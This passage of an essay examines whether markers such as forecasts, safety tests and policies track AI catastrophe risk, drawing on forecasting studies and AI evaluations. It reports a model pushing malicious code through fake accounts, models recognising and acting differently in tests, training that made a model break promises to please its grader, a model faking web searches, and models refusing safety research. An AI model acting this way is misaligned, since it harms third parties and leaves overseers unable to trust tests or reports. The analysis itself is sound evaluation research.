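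Expert judgement is the only one of the three that can address catastrophe directly. Strategists ask experts how they believe a marker relates to the outcome, instead of learning this from data. They must then assume that these beliefs are accurate, although no expert has been able to correct them by watching catastrophes happen or fail to happen. Many cardiologists in the 1980s were wrong about drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats, even though they had seen many patients die. Averaging the opinions of more experts reduces the errors that differ between them, but not the errors they share. If expert opinion, small harms and history all agreed, they would still not be three independent pieces of evidence, because experts base their opinions partly on the other two.

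Experts may be more useful on the narrower question of how much harm a measure could do without affecting the marker. Athey and colleagues show that, if comparability holds and a treatment's direct effect is no larger than some limit, the true effect differs from the index's estimate by at most that limit. Suppose a strategist estimates from test results that a training method lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points. If experts can rule out a direct effect of more than 1 point, the method still looks beneficial. But if they can't rule out a direct effect of 3 points, the strategist doesn't know whether the method makes a catastrophe more or less likely.

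## Do near-term AI events tell forecasters much about catastrophe?

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has asked experts and skilled forecasters which near-term events would change their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe. They said that most of the events they might see by 2030 would barely change their estimates. Even an event that did change them could mislead someone choosing a policy, because forecasters might reasonably lower their estimates after a law passes even if the law itself makes a catastrophe more likely.

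### Measuring what an event would tell

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". To find better proxies, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. Each person estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. They also named events, each at least 10 percent likely, that would change this estimate a lot. The team turned these ideas into 75 forecasting questions.

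Eight superforecasters gave snap judgements on all 75 questions, which helped the team choose a shorter list. The forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. For comparison, they also rated ten popular questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold.

The team scored each question by its "value of information", which is how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. The calculation uses entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For an outcome with probability p, it is

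H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain either way, and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is one half.

In an invented example, a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent. The forecaster would raise this estimate to 30 percent if an event with a 20 percent chance of happening occurred, and lower it to 5 percent if it did not.

| | Chance | Estimated risk | Uncertainty, H |
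|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 10% | 0.469 |
| The event happens | 20% | 30% | 0.881 |
| The event does not happen | 80% | 5% | 0.286 |

The average uncertainty remaining after the answer is 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.286, or 0.405. The answer therefore removes 0.064 of the original 0.469, or 13.6 percent. An answer that settled whether the catastrophe would happen would remove 100 percent. If the event were just as alarming but had only a 1 percent chance of happening, the question would score about 0.5 percent, because the forecaster would almost certainly learn very little.

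### Which events would change their minds?

The table gives average scores for some of the questions, as percentages of the maximum. Eleven experts also took part, but each rated only a few questions.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people, which nobody intended, and the world responds ineffectively | 2050 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of bank accounts, elections, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
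| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts think small groups could soon afford to make a virus capable of causing extinction | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Nobody has built a highly capable AI system that experts consider safely aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| The United States limits how much computing power people or companies can have | 2050 | 0.13% | Not asked |
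| AI can make a high-quality feature film on request | 2028 | 0.00% | Not asked |

Even the best question for superforecasters would remove only about 6 percent of their uncertainty about catastrophe, and they might have to wait until 2050 for the answer. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites (p = 0.025), but their average score was still only about 1 percent.

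The top two scores each depended heavily on one person. For the 2030 question about AI shutting people out, one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5 percent chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Half of this person's extinction estimate therefore came from futures in which the event happened, which gave the question a score of 25 percent for this forecaster. Without that answer, the average would have been about 0.5 percent instead of 3.55 percent. Differences between individual questions were not statistically significant in either group, so the exact ranking means little.

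The experts expected to learn much more from later events. Questions due by 2030 scored 0.63 percent on average, compared with 5.9 percent for those due between 2040 and 2070 (p = 0.043). This is a problem for anyone who wants an early marker. A million deaths would be informative because they would already resemble the catastrophe, but a strategist would want a warning well before then.

Forecasters would learn more from several events together than from one. The team asked seven of the superforecasters about every combination of the first four events in the table. Their average estimate of the risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four events happened, and fall to about 0.3 times that value if none did. Strategists should therefore follow a group of questions rather than look for one decisive sign, although two of these four might not have an answer until 2050.

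All these scores describe how people expect to change their minds, not whether they would be right to.

### What sceptics and worried experts were waiting to see

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI debated the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried expert spent 31.

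The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, while the median worried expert's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 near-term questions that might explain the disagreement, and forecast the most promising ones. Each group's most informative question due by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most from a large rise in superforecasters' estimates of the risk (a median of 1.15 percent of the maximum possible information). Worried experts would learn most if leading alignment researchers halved their estimates (2.43 percent). These answers are reasonable, since respected colleagues might know something new, but a strategist still wouldn't know what evidence would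 have persuaded those colleagues.

One of the strongest questions about AI itself was whether METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1 percent chance by 2030 and would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, to 1 percent, if it happened. The median worried expert gave it a 25 percent chance and would be slightly reassured if it did not happen. For a typical pair from opposite sides, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

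The median person in either group would learn nothing from the answers to six questions. These included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4 percent a year and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before release.

Rosenberg and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low scores. The years before 2030 are only a small part of the time until 2100. The researchers may also have missed better questions. The sceptics' low starting estimates limited how much they could expect to change their minds, because someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent cannot consistently expect more than a 10 percent chance of later putting it above 1 percent. The two groups may also interpret the same event differently. If an AI system resisted being shut down, a sceptic might imagine a harmless technical case, while a worried expert might imagine a system fighting off a government.

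People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. During the project, six worried experts lowered their estimates, and three cited the response of policymakers and the public to AI risk. One dropped from 60 to 30 percent, partly because coordination to slow or stop AI research seemed more likely. In the *Conditional Trees* study, one superforecaster's estimate rose from 0.1 to 0.4 percent between July 2023 and early 2024, and another's rose from 1 to 4.2 percent, although no AI disaster had happened. McCaslin and colleagues think recent events or the exercise itself may have caused these increases. Near-term events might influence forecasters more than the scores suggest, but these changes don't show that the new estimates are more accurate.

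### Have accurate forecasters been right about the risk?

Strategists might hope to rely on whoever has best predicted near-term AI events instead of judging the events themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provided a test of this approach. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, ranging from the next few years to the end of the century.

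By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for experts. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, such as lowering the cost of clean hydrogen.

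Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individually they did not beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

The correlations between accuracy on these questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So the tournament gives strategists no good reason to dismiss either the people who fear AI most or the sceptics as bad forecasters.

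Forecasting skill may still be relevant to long-term risk. The questions covered only about three years, and many concerned topics with little connection to AI. Participants also differed less from one another than a random sample of people would, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or trends that continued. Someone who always bets on the status quo would do well on such questions until the year of a catastrophe.

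The four AI results are good evidence that superforecasters should expect faster AI progress than they did in 2022. The experts were less surprised by that progress, but this is not enough reason to side with them about risk. In the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38 percent for the median superforecaster. The four results largely reflect one surprise, that models improved quickly, and people can agree about how capable AI will be while disagreeing about how dangerous it is. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups thought AI would almost certainly outperform people at most economically relevant mental tasks by 2100, yet their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 100.

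More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. For example, superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance, and experts a 9 percent chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute has also planned a panel of experts, LEAP, that will predict AI progress repeatedly over several years. If the same people also report their estimates of the chance of catastrophe, researchers could see how those estimates respond to surprises, though they still couldn't check whether the estimates were right.

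### When good news comes from a harmful law

The adversarial collaboration also included questions about policy. The table gives the worried experts' median answers.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments enforce an international pause in AI research of at least six months | 5% | 9% | 21.8% |
| An international body that includes the US and China promotes AI safety standards | 25% | 17% | 22.2% |
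| AI regulation | 36% | 18% | 27.8% |
| The US requires tests before AI systems are released | 80% | 21% | 21% |

The first row shows how worried the experts would be in a world where a pause had happened. Governments that could agree on a pause might also be better at handling AI in other ways, and the experts' answers reflect both that and any effect of the pause itself. The row therefore doesn't show that a pause would more than halve the risk, though a campaigner could easily read it that way.

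Rosenberg and colleagues themselves warn that the answers cannot show whether an event would be good or bad in itself, because they believe most participants considered everything they would learn about the world from it. One worried expert said their risk estimate would fall to perhaps 25 percent if the economy grew by more than 15 percent in a year and humanity survived. Such growth would probably mean that very powerful AI existed and had not killed everyone, even though the growth itself would not have made anyone safer.

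A hypothetical law shows how much the evidence a law's passage provides about the risk of catastrophe can differ from the law's effect on that risk. In this example, half of possible worlds are cooperative and the other half are racing to build AI. The law is more likely to pass in the cooperative worlds, but it raises the risk by 1 percentage point wherever it passes.

| | Cooperative worlds | Racing worlds | All worlds |
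|---|---|---|---|
| Share of worlds | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 4% | 12% | 8% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 5% | 13% | 9% |

If the law passes, forecasters should think it 80 percent likely that they live in a cooperative world, so the risk is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 13, or 6.6 percent. If it fails, they are probably in a racing world, and the risk is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 12, or 10.4 percent. These estimates are accurate, so forecasters should be reassured when the law passes. Yet passing the law everywhere would raise the risk from 8 to 9 percent.

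The difference is 3.8 points because worlds in which the law tends to pass would have 4.8 points less risk even without it, and the law itself adds 1 point. This is the same problem as judging a drug by comparing patients who chose to take it with patients who did not.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake. If governments in racing worlds passed the law more often because they were frightened, a law that lowered the risk by 1 point would appear to raise it. If the two chances of passing were swapped, the risk would be 9.4 percent in worlds with the law and 5.6 percent in worlds without it.

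A low value of information does not show that a policy is unimportant either. Suppose the original law added 4.8 points of risk instead of 1. The bad effect would exactly cancel the good news, so the risk would be 10.4 percent whether or not the law passed. The question would score zero even though the law would do enormous harm. So the scores of 0.13 percent for limits on computing power and zero for required testing might each mean that superforecasters thought the policy would do little, or that they expected good and bad considerations to cancel out.

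### A better question for forecasters

Forecasters who want to judge the law should answer a question like "The vote is tied, and a coin toss will decide it. What is the risk if the law passes, and what is it if the law fails?" This should replace the question "What is the risk if the law passes?"

The result of a coin toss is no evidence of whether the world is cooperative or racing, so the difference between the two answers is the effect of the law. In the example, the law adds 1 point of risk in either kind of world. Forecasters should hold fixed everything that happened before the toss, but not what happens afterwards, because if the law would lead a rival country to speed up its AI research, that response is part of the law's effect.

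If a law might help in one kind of world and harm in another, it is better to ask about its effect in each separately. A strategist can then weight the answers by how likely each kind of world is at the time of the decision. Weighting them by how often the law passes in each kind of world would repeat the original mistake.

This question is harder than ordinary conditional questions, and McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters struggled even with those. At first, some gave answers that made extinction together with an earlier event more likely than extinction alone, which is impossible. Nobody can score the answers about catastrophe either, because at most one side of the coin toss ever happens.

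Researchers could still test how well forecasters predict smaller effects. If a regulator chose at random which AI companies to inspect first, forecasters could predict how much the inspections would change the number of serious incidents, and the results would show who was right. There would then be some reason to listen to the successful forecasters about catastrophe, though they would still have to judge whether fewer incidents meant a lower risk of it.

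## When an AI model does better on safety tests, is it safer in use?

There have been no AI catastrophes to check safety tests against, but developers can check whether a test predicts how a model behaves once people are using it. That behavior is still only a surrogate for the true endpoint, but researchers can measure it within weeks of a release. If a test can't predict it, there is little reason to trust the test about more distant outcomes.

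### What proxy task validity requires

Developers use many safety tests to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon. They can't test the dangerous task itself, so they use a safer proxy task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind such tests. One assumption, proxy task validity, is that a model that fails the proxy task cannot succeed at the dangerous one.

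A model that fails the proxy task but can do the dangerous one would show that the proxy task isn't valid. A model that passes the proxy task but can't do harm is a false alarm, which doesn't count against the proxy task's validity.

Borrowing from drug trials, researchers could collect models that can do a safe equivalent of the dangerous task and see whether any of them fail the proxy task. Even if 30 such models all passed, up to about 10 percent of similar models might still fail, at the usual 95 percent confidence. The 30 models should also come from different developers and training methods, because a new kind of model could break the pattern, as torcetrapib did for cholesterol drugs. If a model failed, evaluators would have to show that they had drawn out its best performance on the proxy task.

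Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify the assumption for misuse, if evaluators understand the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They don't see how anyone could justify it for an AI system acting on its own, which might reach the same end in a way no human would. The proxy task would then resemble a marker that reflects only one of a disease's causes.

This assumption concerns what a model can do, but when developers say that a new model is safer, they often mean that it will behave better. To support that claim, they need to know whether changes in test results predict changes in behavior in use.

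### Predicting conduct before release

The closest thing to a validation trial comes from the AI company OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had a new model write it. They counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies, such as deceiving users about tool use. After the new model's release, they counted the same kinds of misbehaviour in its real conversations.

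They compared this method with one of OpenAI's standard tests, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The standard prompts covered only banned content, such as sexual material. When the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the standard prompts correctly predicted the direction of the change 54 percent of the time, barely better than chance. The replayed conversations did so 92 percent of the time.

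This is close to the trial-level question from medicine, but the evidence comes from only three releases by one company. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates, across 60 combinations of release and type of misbehaviour. Some types are probably always more common than others, so a method could achieve a high correlation without predicting any change. For the latest of the three models, GPT-5.4, predictions from replayed conversations were not significantly better than assuming that nothing would change. The worst error was for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

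Correcting a model's failures on the standard test prompts is like treating one of several causes of a disease. Developers can fix the cases the last model failed without learning how the next one will fail. They can partly address this by rerunning last month's conversations with the new model, an option doctors lack because they cannot go back and treat last year's patients with a new drug.

Replaying conversations also has limits. An AI grader labelled both the predictions and the outcomes, so if it missed some kind of deception in both, the prediction would look accurate. Rare failures are also hard to catch. If a model did something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

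### Models that recognise a test

A patient who takes tablets only in the days before a blood test will look better treated than they are. Safety test results can mislead an AI model's developers in a similar way if the model recognises a test and behaves better during it.

Most tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. It often relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. The replayed conversations looked much more like real use, which may be one reason they predicted behaviour better.

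But a model that can identify a test when asked may not do so, or act on it, while doing a task. An incident in 2026 showed that a model's answers can be a poor predictor of its behavior.

### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing how well AI models could hack. It gave them internet access and turned off some safety filters (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. According to AISI, this caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

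Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run in a simulation. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They either asked the model about the situation or let it carry on. When asked, Mythos 5 usually said, with about four pieces added, that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. When left to carry on, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in every run, even with all 16 added. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it went ahead in 3 of 25 runs.

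The edits improved the model's answers but didn't change its conduct. So a model could score better on a safety test that asks what it thinks of an attack while remaining just as dangerous, much as scrubbing off nicotine stains doesn't protect the lungs. The analogy is imperfect because stains don't affect the lungs, whereas a model's judgement may have some influence on its actions, and the direct instruction did prevent most attacks.

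The wording of the question also mattered. In one comparison, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. When the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

### Better behaviour or better recognition?

AISI's team also gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

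| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
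| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but they may not be equally safe. A model that holds back because an attack looks too difficult might go ahead when one looks easy. Prentice's fourth criterion rules out this situation, where the marker is the same but the risk is different.

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 almost never attacked. They also reasoned that they might be in an alignment test, a test of whether they act as intended, much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the fall in attacks comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push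 Malicious Code* (2026).

As a rough calculation, suppose a model never attacks when it recognises a test, and otherwise attacks about as often as Mythos 5 did. It would have to recognise the test in about 98 percent of runs to score 1 percent, as Opus 5 did. A model that recognised the test in only 80 percent of runs, and never attacked in those, would score 1 percent if it attacked in 5 percent of the other runs. That rate is five times the test score, but only a twelfth of the rate for Mythos 5.

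Anthropic's own audits, discussed in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), provide some evidence on test recognition. Awareness of a test shaped a choice in 32 percent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for the later Mythos 5.2. If recognition were about as common in AISI's challenges, it could explain only about a third of the fall for the first three models, and most of the improvement would be real. But the audits used different situations, and AISI's challenges may have been easier to recognise. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how recognition changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so outsiders can't correct for it.

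In medical terms, the worry is that a treatment has changed the marker without affecting the disease. The comparison with the patient and the tablets is inexact in one respect, because training that makes a model more capable may also make it better at recognising tests, while a drug doesn't make patients better at guessing when their next blood test will be.

### Training a model to please its grader

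Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning. A grader, usually automatic, scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers want, but the two look the same as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart. Researchers from OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit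 promise and finishing a task.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

After training, broken promises fell from 24 to 9 percent when the model expected the grader to reward honesty, but rose from 40 to 87 percent when it expected the grader to reward finishing the task. Someone who tested only the first case would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

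This resembles torcetrapib, but that drug's harm probably came from a side effect unrelated to cholesterol. Here, the model's greater sensitivity to the grader seems to explain both the better score and the worse conduct, so developers can't expect to remove the harm and keep the better score.

The experiment shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show that it happens in released models, which also go through safety training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that safety training may not always help. They cite a 2025 project in which Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models against scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. The training carried over to new situations significantly less well when a model was more aware of its graders during training.

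Williams and colleagues later ran tests from that project on GPT-5.2, along with a second group of tests for cheating. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2 percent of runs in one group and 26.8 percent in the other, compared with 0.018 percent of real conversations. This reasoning was also more likely to affect its decisions in these tests than in replayed conversations.

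### Knowledge tests and laboratory work

Some tests can also overstate a danger. Leading models had outscored experts on written tests of biology, and researchers feared that the models could help beginners make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked without guidance on tasks that represent the steps of producing a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading AI models with safety filters off.

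Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 27 percent of participants with AI and 12 percent of those without it would complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2 percent with AI (4 of 77) and 6.6 percent without it (5 of 76).

The trial is good evidence against a gain as large as the forecasters expected, but much weaker evidence that AI was no help. By a standard calculation, the 95 percent interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, which excludes the predicted gain of 15 points. But so few people succeeded that AI might still have doubled a beginner's chance of success. The interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. There were also signs of a modest benefit. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step, and a later analysis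 estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62).

Knowledge probably helps people succeed in a laboratory, but beginners also need practical skill and must notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The written tests therefore resemble the antibody tests for whooping cough vaccines, which measured one cause of protection and missed others.

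This case differs from the vaccine case in two ways. First, a vaccine stays the same after its trial, whereas much stronger models replaced the ones in this trial within a year. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Second, the written tests may still be useful for ruling out danger. Proxy task validity requires only that a model that fails the test can't give dangerous help. The trial is not evidence against that, because its models had done well on the tests.

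### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers can also try to make a model less dangerous by leaving harmful material out of its training. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that removing cyberattack material cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still well above its predecessor's 33 percent.

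These figures can support opposite conclusions. The removal doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but it undid only about a sixth of the rise in score since the previous model. The drop from 90.5 to 81 percent measures the effect of the removal, while whether the release gave attackers a better tool depends on how 81 percent compares with the previous model's 33, or with the scores of other models they could already get.

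Nobody knows how far the score would have to fall before real attacks became less common or less harmful. Doctors had a similar problem with the clot-dissolving drug reteplase, because they didn't know how much or how early blood flow had to improve for patients to benefit.

Unlike patients, however, attackers may try to undo the treatment by training the model further on the material that was filtered out. In research on open-weight protein models, AISI found that filtering the training data was effective, but that the effect might not survive further training. A hacking score measured at release may therefore overstate the lasting protection.

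### What tests still catch

Tests do find real faults. AISI discovered the Mythos 5 attack during a routine test, and its later simulations showed that other models would sometimes do the same. OpenAI's replayed conversations would have revealed the calculator trick before it released the first model that used it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues looked for models that sabotaged safety research. They confirmed no cases of sabotage in the four models they tested, but two of the models often refused to take part in such research. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to keep running tests whose assumptions nobody can justify, as long as they don't use the results to argue that a model is safe.

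A bad test result can be strong evidence even when a good one is not. Suppose that half of all models are dangerous, and that safe models misbehave in 2 percent of tests. The table shows what we could learn from one test in two invented cases.

| | Dangerous models misbehave in | Chance a model is dangerous if it misbehaves | Chance a model is dangerous if it behaves well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models don't recognise the test | 60% of tests | 97% | 29% |
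| Dangerous models usually recognise the test | 6% of tests | 75% | 49% |

When dangerous models usually recognise the test, good behaviour barely changes the starting estimate of a 50 percent chance that the model is dangerous, but misbehaviour still raises it to 75 percent. Developers can therefore use such a test to justify delaying a release, but not to justify going ahead.

One objection is that a model may misbehave in a test because it has worked out that the situation isn't real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of AISI's challenges that its results were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32 percent might overstate what it would do in real use. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such misbehaviour as important evidence. Models also sometimes mistake real situations for simulated ones. Mythos 5 dismissed a real person as simulated, and OpenAI found that models reasoned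 that they were in a simulation in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

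## How should a claim that a policy lowers AI risk be graded?

An AI model can behave better in tests without being safer in use. A safety policy can fail in a similar way, because people respond to it. If a car gets better brakes, its owner may drive faster and lose some of the extra safety, which economists call risk compensation. A policy can therefore improve a marker while the risk stays the same or even rises.

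### How drivers respond to safer cars

The economist Sam Peltzman studied the safety equipment that the US government required in cars. According to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*, he found in 1975 that there were fewer deaths among people inside cars but more among pedestrians and motorcyclists. He tentatively explained this by suggesting that drivers who were less likely to die in a crash drove more "intensely".

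Risk compensation has been hard to detect in national accident figures, which combine many kinds of driver and road. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, where they could measure recklessness more precisely. Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) reports Sobel's conclusion that drivers in safer cars have more accidents but fewer injuries, because their extra recklessness offsets only part of the added safety. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* describes the same pattern after the series cushioned its track walls and strengthened its seats. Accidents became more common, but injuries fell, and nobody died in competition in about 3,000 crashes over five years.

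NASCAR's rule requiring a head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but *Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) found that it also led to more accidents and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. Judging the rule by drivers' injuries alone would miss this added risk. By extrapolation, AI companies are in the drivers' position, since they choose how much risk to take and the public bears most of it.

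### When safety work backfires

Trammell (2024), in *Notes on risk compensation*, applies the idea to existential risk with a simple model. People outside an AI lab do an amount of safety work, S. The lab then decides how capable a system to deploy, C. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is

P = e^(−C/S)

so it falls as the system becomes more capable and rises with safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the lab gets a benefit of C + k, where k is how much better the lab considers life without the system than a catastrophe. The lab wants to maximise P × (C + k), and a little calculus shows that it should choose C = S − k, or no risky system at all if S is smaller than k.

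So once S exceeds k, the lab responds to each extra unit of safety work by adding a unit of capability. The table shows this for k = 1. In the last two columns, the lab is also assumed to gain nothing from capability above 3.

| Safety work | Capability chosen, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
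| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

When safety work doubles from 2 to 4, the lab deploys a more capable system, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls from 61 to 47 percent. If the lab changed nothing, the chance would rise to 78 percent. Compensation is more than full here, as it is whenever k is positive and the lab is below its limit. If the lab thought life without AI was as bad as a catastrophe (k = 0), compensation would be full, and the chance would stay at 37 percent however much safety work anyone did. Compensation would be partial only if the lab thought life without AI was worse than a catastrophe.

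The percentages are only illustrations, but aviation followed a similar pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety improvements led to more crashes because they made flying common. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines and passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

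Trammell expects safety work to backfire when people would rather do without the system than suffer the catastrophe, and fear of the catastrophe is keeping them well below the capability they would otherwise choose. Trammell thinks people usually offset only part of the safety gain, because one of these conditions often fails and people take time to respond. This delay also makes the offset hard to measure, since a study may end before people have changed their behaviour.

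One reader objected that AI companies were not holding back much for safety, so they had little restraint to abandon. Trammell largely agreed in 2024, but expected companies to hold back more as systems became more powerful and dangerous. This had begun to happen by late 2026, when Anthropic said it had postponed training a model on safety grounds. The more restraint companies show, the more seriously strategists should consider that better safety tests might lead companies to abandon it. A policy that raises safety standards and also caps capability would limit this effect.

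### How much time does a six-week delay buy?

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first major stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision.

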